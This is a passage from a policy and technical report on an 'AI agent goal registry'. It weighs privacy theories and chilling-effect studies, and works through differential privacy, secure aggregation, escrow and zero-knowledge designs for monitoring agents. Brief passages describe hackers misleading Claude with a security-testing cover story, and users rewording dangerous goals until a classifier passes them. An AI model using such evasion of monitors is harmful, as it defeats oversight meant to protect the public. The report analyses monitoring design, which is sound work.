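One response is to add a procedure for deciding whether a disclosure is appropriate. In *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe combine contextual integrity with a framework for studying how communities govern shared knowledge, partly to understand why groups react differently to the same flow of information. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or accountable representatives would decide how others may use the data. A registry board might include patients, domestic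 violence workers and security specialists, and have the power to refuse new recipients. The board could still make bad decisions, but people would know who was responsible for them.

Diamantis suggests that the theory could use the perspective of one party, such as the person the information is about. That would make cases like Clara's easier to decide, but it would also favour the hackers who misused Anthropic's model. He doesn't claim that any rival theory is better. His argument is about courts, whereas a goal registry would probably come from a legislature, which could choose the recipients and conditions in advance. The five parameters would be a useful checklist for making those choices, even if they could not settle a later lawsuit.

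### Control and intellectual privacy

Many people think of privacy as control. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* quotes the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". On this view, a compulsory registry always takes away some of Clara's privacy, even if its benefits justify the loss. But if she agrees to register, she has exercised her control and has no complaint.

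Nissenbaum holds that an appropriate flow of information doesn't reduce anyone's privacy, even when it is compulsory, as with disease notification, and that an inappropriate flow doesn't become acceptable because someone clicked "I agree". In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she objects that consent assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. Clara could hardly do so for a registry, since neither she nor the agency would know who might want her entries in ten years. Control is also hard to assign when an entry is about two people. Clara and Peter would both have a claim to control the sentence about his sperm count, and they might want opposite things.

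The American law professor Neil Richards defends a narrower idea, intellectual privacy, which protects people from surveillance while they are thinking, reading and talking with confidants. He argues that people who know someone is watching will avoid unpopular ideas, which harms free thought even if the watcher never punishes anyone. He also criticizes contextual integrity, which, according to Diamantis, he regards as a manipulable "theory of creepy".

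These theories differ on whether four possible registry rules would reduce the user's privacy. The table shows the result under each theory, leaving aside whether any loss might be worthwhile.

| Rule | Privacy as control | Contextual integrity | Intellectual privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clinic search goes into the registry under the user's name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user agrees in the provider's terms that insurers may read the entries | No | Yes | Probably |
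| Providers report agents that order dangerous pathogens | Yes | Probably not | Mostly not |
| Providers report agents that read about dangerous pathogens | Yes | Depends on the setting | Yes |

Contextual integrity and intellectual privacy differ most over the last rule. Scientists in a high-security laboratory might reasonably accept that a safety officer can see what their agents read. Richards's argument would still count against this access, because even those scientists might avoid an awkward question if the officer could see it. Both theories would count against the report if it covered a student reading at home.

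Richards's approach would therefore favour monitoring what agents do over recording what their users want to know. The two are hard to separate for a personal agent, because one instruction can cover both. If Clara tells her agent, "Find out whether I could afford to leave Peter, and book a lawyer if I can", she is asking a private question and requesting an action. A registry that stored the instruction would record the question even if Clara never needed the lawyer.

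## What people accept and how monitoring changes their behaviour

An evaluator applying contextual integrity has to know which norms people hold. Richards, in arguing for intellectual privacy, assumes that people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Researchers have studied norms mainly with surveys, and the effects of being watched mainly with records of what people read or searched for. The two kinds of evidence can conflict, because people often share things that they describe as private in surveys.

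### Changing one detail of a scenario

Researchers use factorial vignette surveys to estimate how much each detail of a scenario, such as the recipient, the purpose or the condition, affects people's ratings when the other details stay the same. They write a short scenario with gaps in it, fill the gaps in many different ways, and ask people to rate each version. If a survey instead asked only whether the government should see data about them, many people would say no, but their answers wouldn't show whether they objected to the government, the type of data or the lack of consent.

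Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, used a survey of this kind to study smart homes. They created 3,840 information flows by combining eight devices, eight recipients and nine types of information with either one of 12 conditions or no condition, leaving out combinations that made no sense. In one flow, a fitness tracker sends its owner's exercise routine to the owner's doctor if the owner has consented. The 1,731 American adults who passed an attention check each rated 82 flows from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable).

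| Condition or recipient | Lowest and highest average score |
|---|---|
| The owner has given consent | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| There is an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
| The recipient stores the information indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |
| The owner's immediate family receives it | 0.49 to 1.38 |
| Government intelligence agencies receive it | −1.52 to 0.58 |

The range for each condition covers all recipients, and the range for each recipient covers all conditions. Consent was the only condition that made a data flow acceptable on average for every recipient, including intelligence agencies. An emergency did so for every recipient except those agencies. Indefinite storage was rated less acceptable than having no condition, perhaps because it made people think about what might happen to the data later. A promise of anonymity changed the score significantly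 in fewer than 10% of comparisons.

A compulsory registry that kept its entries would therefore have several features these respondents disliked. But they rated thermostats and door locks in 2018, and were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

### Sharing chat logs with the government

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked about data much closer to an agent's instructions. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 scenarios each, in which someone received the user's conversations. Seven details varied at random, including the recipient (such as a hospital, a big tech company or a government agency) and the purpose (such as advertising, fighting terrorism or studying the risks of AI to society). Users rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100.

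The average acceptability rating was 37.6, well below the neutral 50. Collecting the conversations without telling the user lowered the rating by 4.15 points compared with asking for consent beforehand, while telling users without asking them was about as acceptable as asking. Leaving in personally identifying information lowered the rating by 2.03 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by 1.36. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect. For example, the rating was 0.23 points lower when the recipient was a government agency rather than a hospital, with a margin of error of about two points either way.

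These estimates add up to a rating of about 42 for a government agency that studies AI risks using anonymised conversations, with users' consent and no identifying information. Without notice or either of the other safeguards, the rating would be about 34. Even with all the safeguards, the average user would consider the sharing somewhat inappropriate.

The recipient made surprisingly little difference here, given how much it mattered in the smart-home survey. The layout may explain part of this. Apthorpe and colleagues listed the recipients one above another, which invites comparison, whereas someone skimming 30 similar paragraphs could easily miss that the recipient had changed from a hospital to an insurer. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that users may draw distinctions that the scenarios didn't capture. Their result is weak evidence that people would treat a safety agency and an advertiser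 alike, but it also doesn't suggest that a safety purpose would make people more willing to share.

These users shared more than their stated concerns would suggest. Although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. They were very unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email in return for more personalised answers, rating the idea 16.6 out of 100. Many personal agents need that access to work.

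Even an accurate survey of preferences may not reveal a privacy norm. *Position* (2025), a critique of how AI researchers apply contextual integrity, argues that privacy norms can serve a collective good and sometimes conflict with the interests of a few people. For instance, patients with an infectious disease might vote against disease notification, but their vote wouldn't show that notification was wrong. The paper recommends treating surveys as a starting point for further investigation. For a registry, surveys are probably most useful for predicting how many people would resent it.

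### What users of AI companions chose to look at

Users may also want to see some of an agent's records but not others. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied AI companions that have long-term memory, wake up on a timer and use tools. They inspected the code and prompts of 12 open-source projects without running them, and interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Nine of the women described their agents as romantic partners.

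One participant let her agent write freely in its diaries and rarely interfered. But when the agent revealed her occupation in a forum post, she had it delete and revise the post. Another participant connected her agent to email, partly so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Both chose not to read everything their agents wrote, but the first stepped in once information about her reached an audience she hadn't chosen.

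Feng and colleagues conclude that visibility should protect the user and needn't expose everything the agent writes. Under their principle of "protective visibility", users should always be able to inspect and correct the records an agent keeps about them, including its inferences. The same applies to any action with consequences beyond the user's relationship with the agent, such as a public post, a message to someone else or a purchase.

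The sample is very small and came from a single social media platform, and the researchers didn't verify what the women said about their own systems. These women also had an unusual reason to respect an agent's privacy. But the principle helps to separate two meanings of "transparency", since it lets users see into the agent, whereas a goal registry lets a monitor see into the users. A registry could satisfy part of the principle by letting users read and correct their own entries.

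Correcting entries would matter most if agents filled them in themselves. Miru, a companion that Feng and colleagues inspected, stores its model's impressions of the user, which may be wrong, whereas GAIA, an assistant, treats only the user's own statements as evidence. An entry drawn from a memory like Miru's could record a guess as the user's goal. Deleting the guess might not remove it immediately, since several of the systems keep old or deleted records for a time.

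### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

On 6 June 2013 the Guardian began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. They described PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, so researchers could study what changed when the public learned about it. When people give up lawful activities because they fear the consequences, lawyers call this a chilling effect.

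Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Penney fitted this equation to the 32 monthly totals:

Views = β₀ + β₁ × (month) + β₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the disclosures) + error

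Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly trend before June 2013. β₂ is the immediate change in level, which should be negative if there is a chilling effect. β₃ is the change in the monthly trend, which should also be negative if the effect grows over time. Penney fitted the same equation to articles that seemed less likely to worry readers.

| Articles | Immediate fall in views | Statistically significant |
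|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | Yes |
| The same without "Hamas" | 24% | Yes |
| 30 that raters found most privacy-sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Penney attributes only about ten percentage points of the 24% drop to something specific to terrorism articles, because Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views at the same time. The comparison with domestic security is less clear than it looks in the last column, since falls of 19% and 26% are not far apart. However, the gap widened to 7% against 25% when Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other.

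The evidence for a lasting effect is fragile because it depends heavily on whether one article out of 48 is included. Views of that article, "Hamas", rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, and Penney had good statistical reasons for excluding such extreme months. But the long-term trend didn't change significantly when the article was included, and went from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000 when it was excluded.

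There was also no true control group, because everyone learned about PRISM at once. The Boston Marathon bombing seven weeks earlier may have raised interest in terrorism, which would make the later figures look low by comparison. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015) reports that 87% of Americans had heard of the surveillance nearly two years after the disclosures. That makes a reaction plausible, but it doesn't show what Wikipedia's readers around the world knew in June 2013.

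### Google searches

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) studied searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, a list of embarrassing topics and Google's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government, a friend or someone else.

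Searches for terms rated more likely than average to get someone in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the disclosures. There was no such fall when the analysis was repeated with a false date in June 2012, so an ordinary summer decline is an unlikely explanation. The result also held when the analysis covered only the five weeks on either side of the disclosures.

Their check on news coverage is much less convincing. They controlled for the number of stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country and week, but that number is the same for every search term, so it can't explain why some terms fell more than others. The estimates for searches that might cause trouble with the government are identical with and without this control. Outside the United States, searches that might cause trouble with a friend fell too. Fear of the NSA doesn't obviously explain that, unless the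 disclosures made people more careful about privacy in general.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study, discussed in StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), found a small but definite change in the United States and none in other countries. The blog calls a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Penney puts the fall in the Google study at 5%, half the later figure. Google supplies only a relative index for each term, so nobody can convert these percentages into numbers of searches or people.

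Some users may have moved their sensitive searches to another search engine. DuckDuckGo, which promises more privacy, still had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google by the end of 2013, but sensitive terms are a small part of all searches, so users could have moved just those without adding much to its traffic. They would still have learned most of what they wanted to know, but anyone monitoring Google could not have told them apart from users who had stopped making those searches.

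Together, the two studies make a modest chilling effect likely, because they use different data and methods but show a fall at the same time in the topics where theory predicts one. Neither can establish how large the effect was or how long it lasted.

### Withholding questions from AI

Newer research on AI relies mostly on interviews and hypothetical scenarios, so it can't show how many questions people avoid asking. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some women feared the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion, or that the chatbot would flag them. Participants also said that chatbots drew out personal details by asking follow-up questions.

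Friendly software can lead people to share personal details despite such fears. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few kept to text because they thought they might reveal too much aloud. An agent that helped its user fill in a registry entry could likewise collect details that the user would have left off a form.

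A specific warning may make people more careful. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants described how a fictional Reddit user would react to an AI tool's estimate of the risk that someone could identify them. Many said the user would rewrite the risky parts in more general terms. Others said the user would delete the post, not post at all or leave Reddit. These are predictions about an invented person, but if people reworded registry entries in the same way, the entries would be vague.

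The threat of punishment probably matters as well. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites research on Twitter users in Hong Kong, who deleted old posts and avoided political topics after a new national security law. In the paper's mathematical model, when surveillance is perfect, whether people speak depends on their boldness and no longer on how strongly they disagree. If registry users behaved similarly, entries about sensitive subjects would come disproportionately from bold people.

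### Vague entries and missing users

Marthews and Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) points out that mass digital surveillance is a weaker sign of official interest in a particular person than a police car by the road. A registry would be harder to forget than a mass surveillance programme like PRISM, because a form requiring the purpose of each task would remind users of the monitoring every time.

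Being vague would also be easier than it was on Google, where a vague search brings worse results. If the registry entry is separate from the instruction, Clara can tell her agent exactly which treatment she wants and enter only "health admin" in the registry, without getting worse help. The registry could prevent this by copying her instruction automatically, but then she would have to choose between being candid with the monitor and getting poorer help from her agent. She might also run an unregistered agent on her own computer or do the search herself.

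All this would make dangerous entries harder to find. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100 million agents are dangerous. Suppose 20 of those 100 have deliberately vague entries. If only 100,000 harmless agents have vague entries, about one vague entry in 5,000 is dangerous, so vagueness is a useful warning sign. If 10 million people with lawful but sensitive goals also write vaguely, the figure drops to about one in 500,000, only twice the rate for all agents. Penalising vagueness would then mostly punish people who wanted privacy.

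Totals would also become less accurate. A regulator watching for a bank run needs customers to declare that they are moving their savings. If customers learn that officials are counting these entries, some may write "household finances" instead, and the count could fall just as the danger grows. Clinic searches might seem to decline after a leak when patients had only stopped declaring them.

The surveys suggest that asking for consent would reduce resentment, but anyone planning harm could refuse. A narrower registry would avoid part of this conflict, because people looking for a clinic or a lawyer wouldn't have to register that goal and so would have no reason to disguise it. To measure the chilling effect, a government could introduce the registry in some randomly chosen regions first and compare how often people used agents for sensitive tasks there and in other regions. The other regions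 would be the control group that the studies of 2013 lacked. The comparison would need anonymous totals from the agents' providers, because people could leave sensitive tasks out of the registry.

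## What the mathematics allows a private monitor to see

Aggregate monitoring means watching totals and patterns across many agents without seeing any one user's record. A monitor that worked this way wouldn't read about Clara's divorce, so she would have less reason to disguise it. But exact totals can still reveal facts about individuals. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of someone who asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each answer covers many people, but the difference between them reveals whether X has the trait. Peter could find out in the same way whether Clara was looking for a divorce lawyer if he had access to a registry's totals.

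The registry could refuse to answer suspicious pairs of questions, but Dwork and Roth point out that a refusal can itself reveal information. They also note that if people can ask sufficiently varied questions, there may be no procedure for recognising every dangerous pair.

### Limiting the effect of one record

Differential privacy deals with this problem by making the answers slightly random, so that adding or removing one person's record barely changes what anyone is likely to see. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, updated the 2006 paper that introduced the idea. In their definition, a method M of publishing results is ε-differentially private if

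Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S)

for every pair of databases x and x′ that differ by one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. The inequality has to hold in both directions, whichever of the two databases contains the extra person. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are more private. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. Choosing ε is a matter of policy.

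Suppose Peter thinks there is a 10% chance that the registry contains Clara's entry for a divorce lawyer, or odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1, a published result can raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 9, a probability of about 23%. This limit applies however much he already knows about the other entries, and no later analysis of the published result can weaken it.

The definition doesn't stop people from learning general facts and applying them to Clara. If the totals showed that people who compare prices for egg freezing often change jobs soon afterwards, Veldt might draw conclusions about an employee it had seen at a clinic, even if she had never registered. Dwork and colleagues give a similar example about smoking and lung disease, and regard such inferences as learning about the population.

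### Ten agents among a million

Suppose a million users have one agent each, and ten of the agents share a harmful goal, such as ordering the genetic material of a particular pathogen. The monitor's task is to count the agents with that goal at ε = 1.

In the central version of differential privacy, users send their true entries to a trusted organisation, which counts them and adds random noise before publishing the result. The noise can come from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|). One extra user changes the true count by at most one, and shifting the Laplace curve by one changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the published count satisfies the definition. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 agents when ε = 1, however many users there are. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the published count exceeds five,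 it will do so falsely about once in 300 counts when no such agents exist, and it will miss a group of ten about as often.

In the local version, each user's device randomises the answer before sending it, so nobody else has to hold the true entries. The usual method is randomised response, which statisticians devised in the 1960s for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. At ε = 1, the device sends the true answer with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" from Clara's device would therefore be only weak evidence that her true answer is yes.

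But the false answers swamp the ten true ones. With no harmful agents, the monitor would expect about 268,941 people to answer "yes", give or take 443. Ten harmful agents would add fewer than five to that number. To estimate how many agents really have the goal, the monitor has to correct for the false answers, which also magnifies the random error. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the variance for each answer as e^ε/(e^ε − 1)². For a million users, the standard deviation is therefore

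√(1,000,000 × 2.718) ÷ 1.718 ≈ 960 agents

A monitor with a trusted centre can easily detect the ten agents, with error rates of one in 300. A local monitor, which has no trusted centre, can't detect them and would need about 5,200 such agents to achieve the same error rates.

A better local method wouldn't help much. *Local, Private, Efficient Protocols for Succinct Histograms* (2015) proves that any local estimate of how common an answer is must have an error at least on the order of (1/ε) × √(log d ÷ n), as a share of the n users, where d is the number of possible answers. The error in a count therefore grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 million users, randomised response would have a standard deviation of about 9,600 agents, while the central figure would still be 1.4. *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) studies a compromise in which an intermediary shuffles the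 randomised answers so that nobody can tell who sent which. Each device can then add less noise for the same protection, but users have to trust the shuffling.

NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the central version is more accurate, but many organisations that collect data aren't trustworthy. In *Differential Privacy in the Shuffle Model*, Cheu (2022) calls the central organisation a single point of failure. Near, Darais and colleagues warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that noise in the published totals doesn't protect the true entries in the organisation's database, which a hacker could still steal.

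### Adding up entries that nobody can read

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let several servers compute a total without any of them seeing the individual entries. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) built a system, Prio, that does this by splitting every entry into random pieces.

In a toy example with two servers, all sums wrap round at 101, so 101 becomes 0 and 102 becomes 1. Clara's agent has the goal that the monitor is counting, so her entry is 1. Her device picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to server A, then sends 65 to server B, because 37 + 65 = 102. Another user's entry is 0, so that device might send 88 to server A and 13 to server B, which add up to 101. Server A now has 37 + 88 = 125, which wraps round to 24, and server B has 65 + 13 = 78. When they publish these subtotals, anyone can add 24 and 78 to get 102, or 1. This total shows that one agent has the goal, but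 neither server can identify whose it is from the pieces it received, because each piece of Clara's entry is equally likely whether she entered 0 or 1.

A dishonest user could send pieces that add up to 50 and ruin the count. Prio therefore requires each device to prove that its entry obeys a rule. For an entry x that must be 0 or 1, the rule can be x × (x − 1) = 0. The device sends each server a piece of the proof, and the servers check it together without reconstructing x. In a test with five servers, a user's device took 26 milliseconds for a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, and the servers handled each response in under two milliseconds on average.

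Prio keeps entries private if at least one server is honest, but the total is sure to be correct only if all of them are. The exact total can also leak information. An attacker who blocks every honest user except Clara, and controls the remaining entries, can subtract those entries from the total to find hers. An attacker who forces her offline can compare the totals before and after. The servers can resist the first attack by waiting until enough registered users have responded. To resist the second, they can jointly add differentially private noise so that no server sees the exact total if at least one of them is honest. A monitor could then get roughly the accuracy of the central version without any one organisation holding the entries.

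### Counting every day for a year

Privacy losses from separate releases add up. If a daily count includes the same users each time at ε = 1, the total after a year is ε = 365, which is effectively no protection. Dividing a yearly total of 1 equally among the days gives each count ε = 1/365 and noise with a standard deviation of 516 agents.

A less pessimistic formula allows a tiny extra probability, δ, on the right-hand side of the definition. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, quote it from earlier work. For k releases, each at ε, the total is

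kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

With 365 releases, δ at one in a billion and a total ε of 1 for the year, each day can have ε ≈ 0.008, which reduces the standard deviation to about 180 agents. Kairouz and colleagues derived the exact limit, which is somewhat better, but ten agents would still be undetectable in any one day's count.

A monitor that only needs to know when a count crosses a threshold can do much better. The sparse vector technique, one of the methods in Dwork and Roth's book, adds noise to both the threshold and each count, and reports only whether the count is above the threshold. Privacy loss comes mainly from alarms, and days without an alarm add nothing to it. With a total of ε = 1 for the year, a standard version could detect a group of about 60 agents, with a 1% chance of missing them on a given day and a 1% chance of any false alarm all year. After an alarm, the monitor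 would have to use more of its privacy budget to continue.

Counting many goals at once requires less noise than counting one goal many times. If each user has only one goal, adding a user changes only one category, so a registry can publish totals for 200 categories with the same noise in each as for a single count. But more categories mean more chances of a false alarm, and with the threshold of five from the earlier example, about half of all 200-category releases would contain at least one. If each user can have three goals, the noise in each total has to be three times as large.

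These calculations assume that someone tracks every release. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same addition rule to software that monitors a running system. For AI agents, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes accounting for the losses across a session as an open problem, because a single task can involve many queries.

### Why one dangerous user stays hidden

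The definition also limits how well a private monitor can detect one person. Let x be a registry that contains a particular dangerous user, and x′ the same registry without that user. Let S be all the published results that would make the monitor raise an alarm. The definition then becomes

chance of an alarm with the user ≤ e^ε × chance of an alarm without the user

The left side is the detection rate, and the last factor is the false-alarm rate. To detect the user 90% of the time with false alarms in only 0.1% of releases, the monitor needs 0.9 ≤ e^ε × 0.001. So e^ε must be at least 900, and ε at least ln 900, or about 6.8.

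The proof holds however the monitor analyses the results, so better software can't raise the limit. At ε = 1, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate could detect the user at most 0.27% of the time. A monitor could detect more by accepting more false alarms, but a second inequality in Kairouz and colleagues' paper shows that one that detects 90% of such users at ε = 1 must also raise an alarm in at least 73% of the releases where the user is absent.

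| ε | Most that one added user can multiply the chance of an alarm | Best possible detection of that user with 0.1% false alarms | Standard deviation of a central count | Standard deviation of a local count, a million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 14 agents | 10,000 agents |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 1.4 agents | 960 agents |
| 3 | 20 | 2% | 0.5 agents | 235 agents |
| 6.8 | 900 | 90% | 0.2 agents | 33 agents |

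The limit is looser if the user was already in the registry and replaced a harmless goal with a dangerous one, because the definition treats this as removing one record and adding another. The factor can then reach e^(2ε), so an ε of 3.4 might be enough.

At ε = 6.8, everyone else loses most of their protection too. Peter's suspicion about Clara could rise from 10% to 99%. In the local version, her device would send the true answer 99.9% of the time, which is almost the same as keeping a registry with names.

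An alarm based on a total may show that a dangerous user exists, but the monitor still has to open individual records to identify that user.

Groups are easier to detect because each additional member can multiply the chance of an alarm by another e^ε. At ε = 1, detecting a group 90% of the time with 0.1% false alarms takes at least seven members in theory, and eight with Laplace noise. Aggregates therefore suit monitoring for trends and campaigns, such as thousands of customers moving their savings out of the same bank. They can also expose lawful groups. If the registry counts a goal that only the members of an eight-person support group have, that group is as visible as a gang of eight.

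What a monitor can see depends largely on whether the registry protects each user or each agent. If it protects each agent separately, someone who runs ten agents with the same goal gets only the weaker protection that applies to a group of ten. This would help a monitor detect one person's swarm, but it would also weaken protection for an ordinary user with ten agents working on a medical problem.

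### Turning sentences into categories

All these calculations assume that the monitor can count how often a goal occurs, but users word the same goal in different ways. "Find me someone who handles divorces" and "I need a family lawyer before Friday" have to go into the same category before anyone can count them together.

The classifier's mistakes can matter far more than the privacy noise. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the ten harmful agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the million harmless ones, as in the earlier false-alert calculation. The count would include about nine harmful agents and 1,000 harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the number of harmless agents flagged would typically vary by about 32 from one batch of goals to the next, enough to hide the nine. Adding Laplace noise of 1.4 agents makes almost no difference. For a group of ten to stand out, the classifier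 could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless agents. At the original error rate, the group would have to contain at least 100 agents.

Users' privacy also depends on who runs the classifier. If the safety agency runs it, the agency receives every sentence, and the privacy of the published totals doesn't protect users from the agency. The provider could run it instead, since it already has the instructions. Anthropic's Clio is one example of a provider's system for finding patterns in conversations. A classifier on the user's device would keep the text there, and the device could send only a category through secure aggregation, but a dishonest user could alter the software. Prio can check that an entry marks exactly one category, but not that the category is correct. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that can't report an impossible speed but can report a false but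 plausible one.

Fixed categories also miss dangers that nobody anticipated. Methods for succinct histograms can find the most common entries without a fixed list, so they might detect an instruction copied across thousands of agents. They would be much less useful if each user described the same plan in different words.

### Opening one record with cause

A monitor can find one dangerous person only by giving up that person's privacy guarantee. Several designs are meant to do this while protecting everyone else.

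*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) divides people into a protected population and a targeted one, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. An agency knows who is in contact with whom but has to investigate people to learn who is a target. It starts with a known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets, until it has found the whole connected group of targets. To look for another group, the agency scores everyone else by closeness to the known targets, for example by the number of shared contacts. It adds Laplace noise to the scores and investigates people in order of the noisy scores. The agency then publishes or acts on a list of confirmed targets, and the noise limits what this list can reveal about a protected person's contacts. The privacy loss from finding k separate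 groups is (k − 1) × ε.

Tests of the private search used a network of 235,710 film actors, with targets generated by a random process. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary search. It fell further behind when there were several medium-sized groups, and both searches found few targets when the groups were small. In every test, e^ε, the most by which the private search could multiply a protected person's risk, stayed below 2.

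Applied to agents, the method might follow messages from one agent to the next, as in the group that attacked Hugging Face. It would be much worse at finding unconnected users with dangerous plans. The agency also sees all the contact data, and *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges that the investigations themselves intrude on people's privacy. The guarantee doesn't limit how many investigations the agency carries out. The paper remarks that an agency could investigate everyone and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0, because the resulting list wouldn't depend on anyone's contacts.

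Kearns and colleagues assume that whether someone is a target is separate from their private data, and that an investigation always determines correctly whether they are one. The first assumption fails in a goal registry, where the user's private goal is what makes them a target. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether rigorous guarantees are possible in that case.

**Release above a threshold.** A registry could keep an entry sealed until, say, 50 people had filed the same one. Cryptography can enforce this by splitting the decryption key among the matching entries so that any 50 pieces reconstruct it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. A lone dangerous user would remain hidden, and an attacker could file 49 fake entries to check whether one real person had a particular goal. Alternatively, the registry could compare each user's entries with a list of suspicious goals and open the user's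 record after the fifth match. This could find a lone dangerous user, but whoever wrote the list could add goals that are private and harmless, such as finding a divorce lawyer.

With **pairwise pseudonymous identifiers**, a user's agent could show a different code to every company it deals with, so a clinic and a law firm couldn't match their records by comparing codes. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose this in an article based on a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and elsewhere. A third-party registry would link the codes to the responsible person and trace an agent on request, much as officials trace a car from its licence plate. The registry's profile of the agent could include its "intent", a general description of what it is trying to achieve. That would make the scheme closer to a goal registry than Estonia's code is. As with Clara's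 registry entries, a shared email address or card could still link the records.

**Escrow.** Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could hold the sensitive data and release it through a legal process if an agent caused harm. Several parties could share this role so that none of them could open a record alone. For example, a key of 7 can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 3x by giving three keyholders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two keyholders can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, but one cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round, as in Prio, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. The keyholders might be a court, a data protection authority and a civil liberties organisation.

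Each record would need its own key, because a shared key would open them all. The keyholders also need a reason to open a particular record, and they can't search sealed text to find one. Escrow is therefore better for tracing an agent after an attack than for finding a dangerous plan beforehand. If the monitor sent the keyholders every alert from a broad screen, they would either spend all their time on harmless users or approve requests without reading them.

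A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Prio uses proofs of this kind. A user might prove that an agent's spending limit is under 500 euros, or that none of its permitted suppliers sells genetic material, while keeping the actual limit and suppliers secret. A rule such as "this goal is harmless" is much harder to express in arithmetic. The user could try to prove that an approved classifier had accepted the text, but the proof would have to cover every step of the classifier's calculation. People could also reword a dangerous goal until it passed, without anyone seeing the wording. The hackers who told Claude that they were testing security could have proved that their cover story met the rules. The provider would at least have to certify that the hidden text was the instruction the agent received.

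The designs fail in different ways when a thief breaks in or a government orders someone to cooperate.

| Design | Whom users must trust | What happens if that party is breached or compelled |
|---|---|---|
| Central differential privacy | The organisation that holds the entries | It exposes every stored entry |
| Local differential privacy | The maker of the software on the device | An update could switch off the noise; old answers reveal little |
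| Secure aggregation | At least one server for privacy, and all of them for correct totals | One honest server still protects the entries; if all cooperate, they can reconstruct any entries whose pieces they kept |
| Kearns and colleagues' search | The agency that holds the contact data | It exposes everyone's contacts and the list of people it investigated |
| Release above a threshold | Whoever sets the threshold and the list, and keeps out fake users | A lower threshold, a longer list or fake entries can expose one user |
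| Pairwise identifiers | The registry that links the codes | It joins a user's separate dealings under one name |
| Escrow by several parties | Enough keyholders to block an improper request | Too few keyholders can open nothing; enough of them can open any record |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The authors of the rule, the checkers and the provider that certifies the text | The text can stay hidden, but a dangerous goal may pass; the provider can still reveal the original instruction |

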